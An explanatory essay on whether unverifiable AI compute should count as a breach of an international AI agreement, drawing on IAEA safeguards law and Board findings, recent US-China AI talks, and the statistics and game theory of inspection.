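# Should Unverifiable Compute Count as a Violation of an International AI Agreement?

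## What it means to lose the ability to verify

Verification is the part of an international agreement that lets one party check what another is doing. Loss of verifiability means that inspectors can no longer confirm, for whatever reason, that a party has kept its obligation. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with such losses for decades. The same problem would arise under an AI compute agreement. This is an agreement between states that limits AI training or deployment, or requires reporting of it, and inspectors check compliance by monitoring AI chips and data centres.

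Suppose that such an agreement is in force, and an inspector makes a routine visit to a declared data centre, meaning one its government has listed as open to inspection. The site holds 100,000 AI chips. On the previous visit, the inspector sealed the networking cabinets and left cameras running in the halls. One seal is now broken, and the camera record has a 24-hour gap. The operator's staff blame a power fault and say an electrician cut the seal to reach a cable. The chip count is correct. The inspector finds no evidence of a forbidden training run at the site but cannot rule one out.

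### What the agreement would limit

The stricter proposals cap the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one such agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Verification is central to the draft because its drafters assume that the parties do not trust each other.

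A milder version would require only that developers give notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that supply computing power would check for that notice before granting access.

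Both versions rely on chips because the alternatives are hard to inspect. Researchers cannot yet reliably prove to an outsider what is going on inside a model, and data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and test, and a frontier model needs a great many of them, usually in large data centres. According to the Board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But the Board also warns that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and that monitoring equipment used between rival states would itself have to detect tampering.

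A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Chips process a very large amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Deployment means using the finished model, for instance to answer questions or write software.

Losing a day of inspection has different consequences for training and deployment. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks, but once it ends, someone can copy the weights and carry them out of the building. An inspector who arrives after that is too late. A forbidden deployment continues for as long as the model is running, so an inspector who returns after a gap may still catch it. But deployment can use small groups of chips scattered over many sites, which makes it harder to detect in the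 first place.

The significance of a day without verification depends on the size of the site and the agreement's compute limit. A chip of the Nvidia H100's generation performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A hundred thousand such chips would perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. If the agreement capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about a third of the cap, which is too little to hide a whole forbidden run but enough to hide the last third of a run that began elsewhere. At a site with 5,000 chips, one unverified day would allow less than 2% of the cap, and an inspector could reasonably worry less.

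### How nuclear inspectors keep track

Much of the vocabulary for lost verification comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Nearly every country that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors visit, take measurements and report to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and reports to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board makes the formal finding of non-compliance, meaning that a state has breached its safeguards agreement.

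The main worry in nuclear safeguards is diversion, the use of safeguarded material for weapons or another forbidden purpose. Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, also covers cases where the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place.

Inspectors cannot watch every drum of uranium all year, so they measure the contents once and seal the drum. The agency's traditional metal seal has scratches on its inner surface, which staff record before use and compare after removal to detect a substitute. Cameras cover the exits that material would have to pass through. If the seal matches and the images show nothing unusual, inspectors can still rely on the earlier measurement. This unbroken record, kept by seals, cameras and inspections, is called continuity of knowledge. When it breaks, inspectors restore confidence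 through re-verification, which is a new measurement or inspection.

Verification is harder to restore for AI compute than for nuclear material. If plutonium is missing, a new measurement can find the shortage. After a forbidden training run, every chip is still in its rack, so recounting the chips would not show what they computed on the day that went unmonitored. The inspector is missing a record of how the chips were used. Other evidence might help rebuild that record, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings or the operator's own logs, if they survive and the inspector has some reason to believe them.

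### Events and causes

A broken seal means the protection failed at one point, and cameras or other seals may still cover what happened there. Lost monitoring leaves a period with no data. Refused access is usually worse for the inspector than either, since it also blocks the re-verification that might repair the damage. Each of these events can result from an accident, outside interference, or the party's own choice, and the inspector has to infer which.

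| Event | Accident | Outside interference | The party's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | A forklift snags the wire | A thief opens the cabinet | Staff cut the seal to rewire a rack |
| Lost monitoring | A power cut stops the cameras | A third country's hackers wipe the footage | The operator turns the cameras off |
| Refused access | Floodwater closes the site | A foreign army holds the road | Guards turn the inspector away |

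Only the last of these nine cases is strictly a refusal. A flood also keeps the inspector out, though nobody has refused entry.

A loss of the ability to verify is benign if it has an innocent cause, such as equipment failure, accident or war. Most benign losses come from accidents and outside interference, but a deliberate act can also be innocent. For example, staff may cut a seal to stop a coolant leak. A government may also keep inspectors out for reasons unrelated to a forbidden run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects some states to see verification as a threat to the security of their systems, because even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

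Outside observers can easily confuse deliberate and accidental losses of verification, since a party that wants to avoid monitoring for a day has a motive to stage a power cut. Responsibility can also be unclear. A data centre often belongs to a private company, and the government may not know that the company's engineers disabled a camera. An agreement between states would have to settle whether that is the government's own act or something closer to outside interference.

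### Five possible rules

What follows from the inspector's report depends on the rule that the parties have written into the agreement. Here "noncompliance" has the same sense for an AI agreement as the IAEA's term has for a safeguards agreement. The parties could choose among five rules, or combine some of them:

- An evidence rule makes a loss of verifiability one fact to weigh with others, with no automatic effect. The broken seal and the missing day would go into a file with the chip count and the power records, and the party would face no finding unless the file as a whole pointed to a forbidden run.
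- A procedural-breach rule makes it a breach in itself to refuse or disable monitoring, whatever that may have hidden. The electrician's cut would probably count as a breach, unless the agreement had an exception for emergency repairs, while a genuine power fault in the cameras would not.
- A burden-shifting rule requires the monitored party to restore confidence by a deadline after a loss, and failure to do so counts as noncompliance. The government would have, say, 30 days to produce logs and meter readings good enough to account for the missing day.
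- A deemed-violation rule treats a loss as if the forbidden training run or deployment had taken place. The government would face the same consequences as for a proven run, even if the electrician's story were true.
- A shutdown rule obliges the party to switch off hardware whose use the inspector cannot verify, without any finding of fault. The affected chips would stay off until the inspector had working seals and cameras in place again.

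These rules differ in what the inspector must establish. The procedural-breach rule requires a judgement about who broke the seal and why, which may be impossible to determine. A deemed-violation rule disregards the cause, so it is simple to apply but puts an innocent party at the most risk. A shutdown rule avoids the question of blame, but it only prevents further unmonitored computation, and the chips may already have done prohibited work during the gap in monitoring.

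### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government has announced a binding AI compute agreement as of early December 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights sets no limits on compute. The United States and China, the two countries a compute agreement would most need, have only talks and some broad statements by their leaders.

The talks began as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue was part of a round of economic consultations in September. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both points and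 listed the next round for November.

The channel's purpose is clear. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that US and Chinese security experts had warned days earlier that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either capital minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. How the channel would work is much less clear. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, so a day of missing camera footage may or may not qualify. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

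Some in Washington also resist anything resembling an inspectorate. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warning that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. The same distrust also affects the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes any US-China discussion of AI safety as vulnerable to concerns over intent, access and verification.

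Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not gone into the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). A day later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The military understanding goes somewhat further than one that Xi reached with Joe Biden in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes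 that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. It concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit how much computing power a country may devote to training.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Barbados on 23 November, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks from frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This general call for verification leaves open whether anyone would monitor chips and what should happen if that monitoring fails.

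The most direct joint work on verification came out on the day of the Security Council speech. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western authors and published by the Safe AI Forum, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that another country can check. A compute agreement would need claims roughly like "this site ran no training job above the cap in October", and nobody can check such a claim for the lost day in the data centre. The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

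## What safeguards treaties say when the inspector cannot verify

The IAEA's legal texts allow its Board of Governors to act when inspectors cannot verify that a state has not misused nuclear material, even if nobody has shown that it did. Lawyers and former officials disagree about whether the state is then in non-compliance. The Board has rarely had to settle that question, because it has usually had other grounds for finding non-compliance.

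### From the inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA's founding Statute of 1957 deals with non-compliance in part of one paragraph, Article XII.C. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it at once. It must also report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. A state that fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time can lose technical assistance, supplied equipment and its rights as a member. Heavier penalties, such as general economic sanctions, are left to the Security Council.

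All these duties apply only after someone has found non-compliance. Article XII.C makes no provision for an inspector who cannot tell whether a state has complied. The article's origin may be one reason. Findlay (2015) explains in *Proliferation Alert!* that it was meant for the agency's own projects with member states, and that governments only later came to read it as covering all safeguards agreements. The Statute also has a looser route in Article III.B.4, under which the agency notifies the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Findlay suggests that the agency could use this route when it has strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence.

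### What the model agreement adds

The Statute's inspection powers take effect through each state's safeguards agreement. The model text, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA issued in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, does not contain the word "non-compliance".

Paragraph 28 sets the objective as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that the words "purposes unknown" spare the agency an unrealistic standard of proof, since inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon. But he does not think the Board can conclude that a state diverted material just because it does not know where the material went. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities,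 so the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not.

Most problems never reach the Board. According to Findlay, the head of the safeguards department gives the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies and anomalies, and most entries are minor and have technical causes such as equipment breakdowns. The model agreement provides a series of steps for the more serious ones.

Suppose a seal breaks on a plutonium store. Under paragraph 68, the state must send a special report without delay if the containment has changed unexpectedly and someone could have removed material. The agency can then ask for a special inspection under paragraph 73, either to check that report or because it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. A special inspection goes beyond the routine schedule, the usual locations, or both. But under paragraph 77 the agency must consult the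 state first, and any extra access needs the state's agreement.

If the state will not agree, paragraph 18 lets the Board decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there has been no diversion, and call on the state to take it without delay. The state cannot postpone the action by starting arbitration.

Under paragraph 76(d), a state that concludes that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access must promptly make arrangements with the agency so that inspectors can still do their job. The Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. Carlson's example is a major safety problem at a site. A flooded data centre would be a fair equivalent under an AI compute agreement. The government could keep inspectors out of the building, but it would have to help them find another way to check the chips. Carlson found that no state had invoked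 the paragraph by 2022, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Paragraph 19 comes last and applies if the Board, after examining the Director General's information, concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing. The Board may then make the reports described in Article XII.C and, where applicable, impose the penalties listed there.

This is a much lower threshold than proof of diversion, because the Board only has to decide what the agency can and cannot establish. If the governors put the chance of diversion at one in five, they could not find on the balance of probabilities that diversion had occurred, but they could easily find that the agency was unable to rule it out.

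Two protections for the state offset the low threshold. First, the Board must take account of the degree of assurance provided by the safeguards already applied. If the seal on the plutonium store broke but two cameras kept running and showed nobody at the door, the agency has lost very little assurance. Second, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance". The IAEA model text sets no time limit for this and does not define "reasonable". These protections matter more because the state cannot challenge the Board's finding before a tribunal, since paragraph 22 sends most disputes to arbitration but exempts findings under paragraph 19.

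Both protections would carry over to AI, though the second would work less well. A governing board could consider a site's size when judging the degree of assurance, since an unverified day matters much less at a small data centre than at a large one. Reassurance would be harder to give, because inspectors can account for plutonium by measuring it again but cannot do the same for past computation.

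### Why the drafters wrote paragraph 19

Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from a review that American participants in the negotiations prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They completed the classified review in 1984, and the agency released it in 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997).

According to the review Carlson quotes, the drafters, a committee of the Board, doubted that the IAEA would ever be able to prove diversion, because real cases were unlikely to be so clear-cut. A Board that had to wait for proof might therefore never act, so paragraph 19 allowed it to use its powers under the Statute even without "a definitive finding of non-compliance". The committee also wanted to protect states from action over "trivial" issues that had no real bearing on diversion, partly by requiring the Board to hear the state's reassurances. But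 a state that fails to use this opportunity, the review notes, gives the Board an additional ground for action.

The review is useful but should be read with some caution. Members of one delegation wrote it more than a decade after the event, although participants from other countries checked the text. The official records behind it are not public. Governments have also disagreed about what the drafters intended. In 1995 the IAEA's secretariat asked the Board to confirm that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, which means looking for material the state never declared. Brazil's governor replied that she had studied the committee's records at length and that they did not support the secretariat's account of the drafters' intentions. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran*, a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, quotes her statement and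 argues that the Board never truly agreed on the wider mandate. The IAEA says the Board has confirmed that mandate many times since 1992.

The argument over scope affects how paragraph 19 can work, because if inspectors must show that a state has no undeclared material anywhere, they will fall short in many countries that have done nothing wrong. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes how the agency handles this. The agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Egypt has not, so the agency vouches only for the material Egypt has declared, and the Board does not treat that as non-compliance.

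In practice, a finding that the inspector cannot verify has to rest on a particular doubt, such as a mismatch in the accounts or a refusal to let inspectors in, rather than on a general lack of certainty. An AI compute agreement would need the same limit, since no inspector could prove that a large country had no secret data centre.

### Does inability to verify amount to non-compliance?

Carlson thinks the Board can find non-compliance under paragraph 19, because that paragraph allows it to make the reports described in Article XII.C, which are reports of non-compliance. He takes the word "may" in the paragraph as conferring a power, and argues that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. The Board still needs sufficient suspicion of diversion, and it must weigh how far the state has cooperated.

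Carlson separately argues that refusing inspectors can itself be non-compliance. He treats non-compliance as a material breach, which the law of treaties defines as the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. A state that blocks a special inspection, or ignores a call under paragraph 18, stops the agreement from working, and the Board can then find non-compliance without deciding whether diversion occurred. Carlson limits this to states that make no good-faith effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, so a government that closed a site after an accident and offered alternatives would not be refusing.

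Under the rival reading, paragraph 19 is a separate, discretionary ground for reporting. The Board could tell the Security Council that the agency cannot verify, without declaring that the state has broken its agreement. UNIDIR reads "may" as leaving reporting to the Board's discretion. Findlay likewise sees the wording of paragraphs 18 and 19 as a deliberate departure from the automatic process that the Statute seems to require.

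The discretionary reading fits inability to verify better. The drafting history describes what the Board can do when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance, and it would be odd if the Board were then meant to find non-compliance anyway. Carlson could reply that "definitive" refers only to proof of diversion, but practice also supports the discretionary reading. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. According to Findlay, the Director General made clear that he was not reporting a breach, and both governments later agreed to extra safeguards that solved the problem. Those reactors were under an older type of agreement that has no paragraph 19, so the precedent is only suggestive. But when the Board acted against North Korea in 1993, the Director General's report to member states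 also listed non-compliance and inability to verify separately.

Carlson's argument about refusal is better supported. States are obliged to let inspectors in, and a state can breach that obligation regardless of what the inspectors would have found. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists obstructing inspectors and interfering with safeguards equipment as examples of non-compliance. But the glossary has no legal force, as Findlay points out, and the model agreement never states that refusal is non-compliance.

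### What the Board has found

UNIDIR and Findlay describe the Board's six findings from 1991 to 2011. The Board made a second finding against Iran in 2025. The table leaves out later resolutions that extended the findings against Iraq and North Korea.

| State and year | What the Board relied on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Undeclared material and activities | Proven undeclared acts |
| Romania, 1992 | An undeclared reprocessing experiment that Romania itself reported | Proven undeclared acts |
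| North Korea, 1993 | Refusal of a special inspection after its declaration did not match inspectors' results | Inability to verify, alongside a finding of non-compliance |
| Libya, 2004 | An undeclared enrichment programme that Libya disclosed | Proven undeclared acts |
| Iran, 2005 | Many failures to report material and activities | Proven undeclared acts |
| Syria, 2011 | Failure to declare a building that was "very likely" a reactor | An undeclared act, judged very likely |
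| Iran, 2025 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared material, and inability to rule out diversion | Both |

The Board has never based a finding solely on an inability to verify. In the two cases where it cited that ground, the state had also failed to cooperate.

Romania and Libya disclosed their own violations. In 1992 Romania's new government reported that its predecessor had secretly carried out small-scale reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used nuclear fuel, in 1985, and it asked for a special inspection. The Board adopted no resolution. Its chair took note of the Director General's report of non-compliance, and the case went to the Security Council for information only. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had spent more than a decade trying to develop uranium enrichment. The Board found non-compliance but praised Libya's cooperation, and again reported the matter for information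 only. No sanctions followed. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, notes that the United States lifted some of its existing sanctions on Libya within weeks.

Syria is the closest the Board came to a pure case of lost verification. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria then refused them further access and information. Goldschmidt, Heinonen's predecessor as head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that the Director General's report on Syria could already count as a report of non-compliance under paragraph 19. He wanted the Board to demand access within 30 days, followed by a special inspection if Syria did not comply.

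In June 2011, after the Director General concluded that the Syrian building was very likely a reactor, the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare it. Seventeen governors voted in favour, six voted against and eleven abstained. Findlay points out that the finding did not rest on paragraph 19 or on Syria's refusal to cooperate. The Board chose to infer a forbidden act from incomplete evidence rather than rely on the simpler and better documented fact that Syria had kept inspectors out.

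Two other states avoided a finding despite clear breaches. South Korea told the agency in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched milligram quantities of uranium in 2000 without reporting it. It had also failed to report separating plutonium. The Board called this a matter of serious concern but noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea had cooperated and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The Director General reported in 2005 that Egypt had repeatedly failed to declare material and facilities. The undeclared material included 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making nuclear fuel, and some enriched uranium fuel rods. Egypt said it had been unsure of its obligations. Its scientists had published some of the work, and some of it was decades old.

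Carlson explains both outcomes as a shift in the burden of proof. When a state has failed to declare something, the agency presumes that the failure may be part of a plan to divert material, and the state has to convince it otherwise. South Korea and Egypt did so. But Goldschmidt considers both cases plain non-compliance and thinks politics helped to decide them. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons at the time, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. Egypt then benefited from the South Korean precedent. Goldschmidt rejects the excuse that Egypt's activities were old, because some of the experiments took place between 1990 and 2003.

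His remedy is to treat any special report on a single state's safeguards problems as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. Findlay shares some of the frustration. The Board has never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, and it has become more divided with each case it has voted on, from Iraq to Syria. But Findlay opposes making the process automatic, because any definition would be hard to apply in the ambiguous cases where it was most needed.

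Findlay is probably right about ambiguous cases, but South Korea's case was clear because the government had admitted the experiments. The main objection to a more consistent rule is that it would punish states for admitting violations. Libya's treatment weakens that objection, since it shows that the Board can find non-compliance and still recommend no penalty.

### The closest of the five rules

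The nuclear texts come closest to a burden-shifting rule. When the agency cannot verify, the state must supply the missing assurance, and if it does not, the Board may act. But the texts set no deadline and do not require the Board to act. The Board must also weigh the assurance it already has, as it would under an evidence rule. Carlson's view of refusal would add a procedural-breach rule, though he has to infer it from general treaty law.

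These texts provide no basis for a deemed-violation rule, because a finding under paragraph 19 leaves open whether the state diverted anything. They also contain no shutdown rule. The closest provision is the Board's power to ask for the return of supplied equipment, but that comes at the end of the process, whereas a shutdown rule would apply at the start. If negotiators copied paragraph 19 into an AI compute agreement, its governing board could act on the missing day at the data centre after hearing the government's explanation, but the government could not be sure that the board would act.

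How a board uses that freedom depends on its members' politics and patience, which are hard to predict from the wording. A reader of "every reasonable opportunity" in 1972 could not have predicted that Syria would get three years between the inspectors' only visit to Dair Alzour and the Board's finding.

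## What statistics and game theory say about missing evidence

Paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's Board act when inspectors cannot verify compliance, but it does not specify how strongly the gap should count against the state. The answer depends partly on probability. Honest parties can lose a camera too, so the loss is evidence of cheating only to the extent that cheating parties lose cameras more often. The answer also depends on incentives, because governments will adapt to whatever rule the Board applies.

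### Counting plutonium

Inspectors cannot count the dissolved plutonium in a reprocessing plant the way they count sealed drums, so they rely on material accountancy, which works like a stocktake in a shop. The difference between what the books show and what the plant actually holds is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

With perfect measurements, material unaccounted for (MUF) at an honest plant would be zero. Because real measurements have errors, inspectors expect a nonzero MUF at any plant that handles material in bulk. The standard error of MUF is the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement error alone produces. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, so a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have a standard error of 80 kg. That is ten times the significant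 quantity of 8 kg, the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

The inspector must choose how large a shortage will trigger an alarm. With a lower threshold, the inspector catches more diversions but accuses more honest plants. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% false-alarm probability puts the threshold at 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of triggering an alarm, the true loss must be another 1.65 standard errors above the threshold, for a total of about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities). The table shows the results for other thresholds at the same plant.

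| False-alarm probability | Shortage that raises an alarm | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Chance of detecting a 264 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 1.3% | 83% |
| 5% | 132 kg | 6% | 95% |
| 20% | 67 kg | 23% | 99% |

In the 8 kg column, the chance of an alarm at every threshold is hardly higher than at a plant that has lost nothing. To have an even chance of catching an 8 kg loss, an inspector would have to raise an alarm at any shortage of 8 kg or more, which would mean accusing 46% of honest plants. Some critics also consider 8 kg too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives estimates of 3 to 6 kg for the plutonium needed to build a 20-kiloton weapon, depending on the builder's skill.

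Real plants have had the same problem. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the large plant that Japan was building at Rokkasho. Using the same formula and a 1% uncertainty, Miller found that a loss would have to reach 246 kg before accountancy could be expected to detect it. Lyman thinks the agency should accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as airline passengers have done since the September 2001 attacks. The comparison is not very convincing, because a false alarm at an airport delays a traveller by a few minutes, while a false accusation of diversion could damage relations between governments for years.

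Inspectors also have to detect a loss in time. The IAEA estimates in its glossary that a state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb components in one to three weeks, or in one to three months if the plutonium were still in used fuel. According to Lyman, the standard timeliness goals are to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within one month, of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. These deadlines can be longer in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

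An annual stocktake cannot meet a goal of detecting diversion within a month. If the 8-tonne plant took stock every month, it would handle about 667 kg in each period, with a standard error of 6.7 kg. It could then detect a loss of about 22 kg, far less than with an annual stocktake, though this estimate leaves out errors in measuring material still inside the equipment. Monthly stocktakes are less effective against slow diversion, since someone could reach 8 kg in a year by taking 0.7 kg a month. Adding up the monthly figures gives only limited help, because some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, repeat in every measurement and do not average out.

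A large shortage can still have an innocent cause. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. According to Lyman, the plant's safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to confirm the cause. The accounts showed that plutonium was not where it should have been, but someone had to look inside the plant to find out why. Some discrepancies at Japanese plants remained unresolved for much longer.

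Because accountancy is weak at large plants, inspectors there depend heavily on seals and cameras. A broken camera therefore matters most at the sites where a new measurement is least able to make up for the lost footage. Under an AI compute agreement, inspectors would face this problem at every site.

### How often a lost monitor means cheating

The more often monitoring devices fail innocently, the weaker a failure is as evidence of cheating. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI compute agreement relies on 20,000 monitoring devices, each with a 0.5% chance of failing innocently in a given year. Real failure rates for AI hardware could be quite different. The inspector can then expect 100 innocent failures a year. If there is also exactly one cheater, whose cheating causes a failure with probability 0.9, the expected total is 100.9, and a given failure has about a 0.9% chance of being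 due to cheating.

Re-verification makes a loss that stays unexplained much stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose it clears 98% of benign losses and wrongly clears 10% of cheating. Two benign losses remain, against 0.81 from cheating, so about 29% of the losses still unexplained are cheating. That is a good reason to investigate further, but it falls short of the balance of probabilities. A board that found a forbidden run in every such case would be wrong about 71% of the time.

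What a refusal adds depends on how often innocent parties refuse.

| What the inspector knows | Benign cases | Cheating cases | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device has failed | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Re-verification did not clear the loss | 2 | 0.81 | 29% |
| The party refused re-verification, as 1% of innocent parties and 90% of cheaters would | 1 | 0.81 | 45% |
| The party refused re-verification, as 20% of innocent parties and 90% of cheaters would | 20 | 0.81 | 4% |

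The cheater behaves the same way in the last two rows, but refusal is weaker evidence of cheating in the last row because innocent parties there often have some other reason to keep inspectors out. An agreement can therefore make refusal stronger evidence by giving innocent parties fewer reasons to refuse, for example by letting them choose between several ways of restoring confidence.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that somebody is cheating. If the chance of a cheater in a given year were only one in ten, the 29% would fall to about 4%. According to the textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, which suggests a low initial estimate of that chance. But nobody has any record of behaviour under an AI compute agreement, and two governments that distrust each other would probably start with very different estimates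 and draw different conclusions from the same broken camera.

The example also assumes that devices fail independently, but a power cut can disable many at once. This matters because a cheater hiding a large training run would also have to blind many devices at once. If failures were independent, fifty in one hall on one night would almost never happen by chance, but a power cut could easily cause them. To judge a cluster of failures, the inspector therefore needs to know how often power cuts and similar events happen at that site, more than how often a single camera fails.

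Inspectors need not re-verify every device. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items to check, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the total number of items, D is the number tampered with and β is the accepted chance of missing all of those. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed servers. For a 90% chance of finding at least one bad seal, an inspector would have to check 9,000 servers if only one seal were bad, but just 228 if a hundred were. Large training runs need many chips, which makes tampering to hide one easier to detect. But the formula assumes that tampering leaves a mark the inspector will recognise, and a server whose seal failed by accident for a day may look the same whether or not it did forbidden work.

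### What an announced inspection can deter

A government can study the inspection rules before it decides whether to cheat, and it can tamper with the evidence afterwards. The base-rate example leaves this out because it takes cheating as a fixed fact, like whether a patient has a disease. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) accounts for it by modelling verification as a statistical test in which one player may manipulate the data.

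Melvin Dresher analysed an early game of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1962. The inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover. The inspected party wants to commit one violation and can see when the inspector comes. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises and solves Dresher's game. The smallest case has two periods and one visit. If a violation succeeds, the inspected party gains one point and the inspector loses one, and the reverse happens if it is caught.

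If the inspector always visited in the same period, the party could cheat safely in the other. The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. The party violates in the first period with probability one third and gains a third of a point on average, so random timing reduces the gain from cheating but does not eliminate it.

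Michael Maschler changed the game in 1966 by letting the inspector announce the odds of a visit in advance and commit to them. In his version, even a caught violation is bad for the inspector, because the agreement failed to deter it. Full compliance cannot last without a commitment, since an inspector who expected it would see no need to use a visit, and cheating would then become safe. Commitment prevents this by keeping the visits going at the announced odds even when the inspector expects to find nothing. The party can no longer gain by cheating, and von Stengel shows that it acts legally as long as inspections remain. Once it has seen the last visit, it is free to violate.

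This result assumes that the party believes the announcement and that a visit during a violation is certain to catch it. Lost monitoring undermines the second assumption, because an inspector may arrive on time and still be unable to tell what happened.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, allows for both missed violations and false alarms. Let d be the state's gain from an undetected violation, b its loss from a detected one and f its loss from a false alarm. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a violation. The state prefers to comply if

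b(1 − β) > dβ + fα

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. The false-alarm term on the right makes deterrence harder, because false alarms reduce what a state gains by being honest. If a state gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 6 from a detected one, inspectors need to detect more than 40% of violations to deter cheating when there are no false alarms. If an honest state faces a false alarm 20% of the time and loses 2 each time, they need to detect more than 44%.

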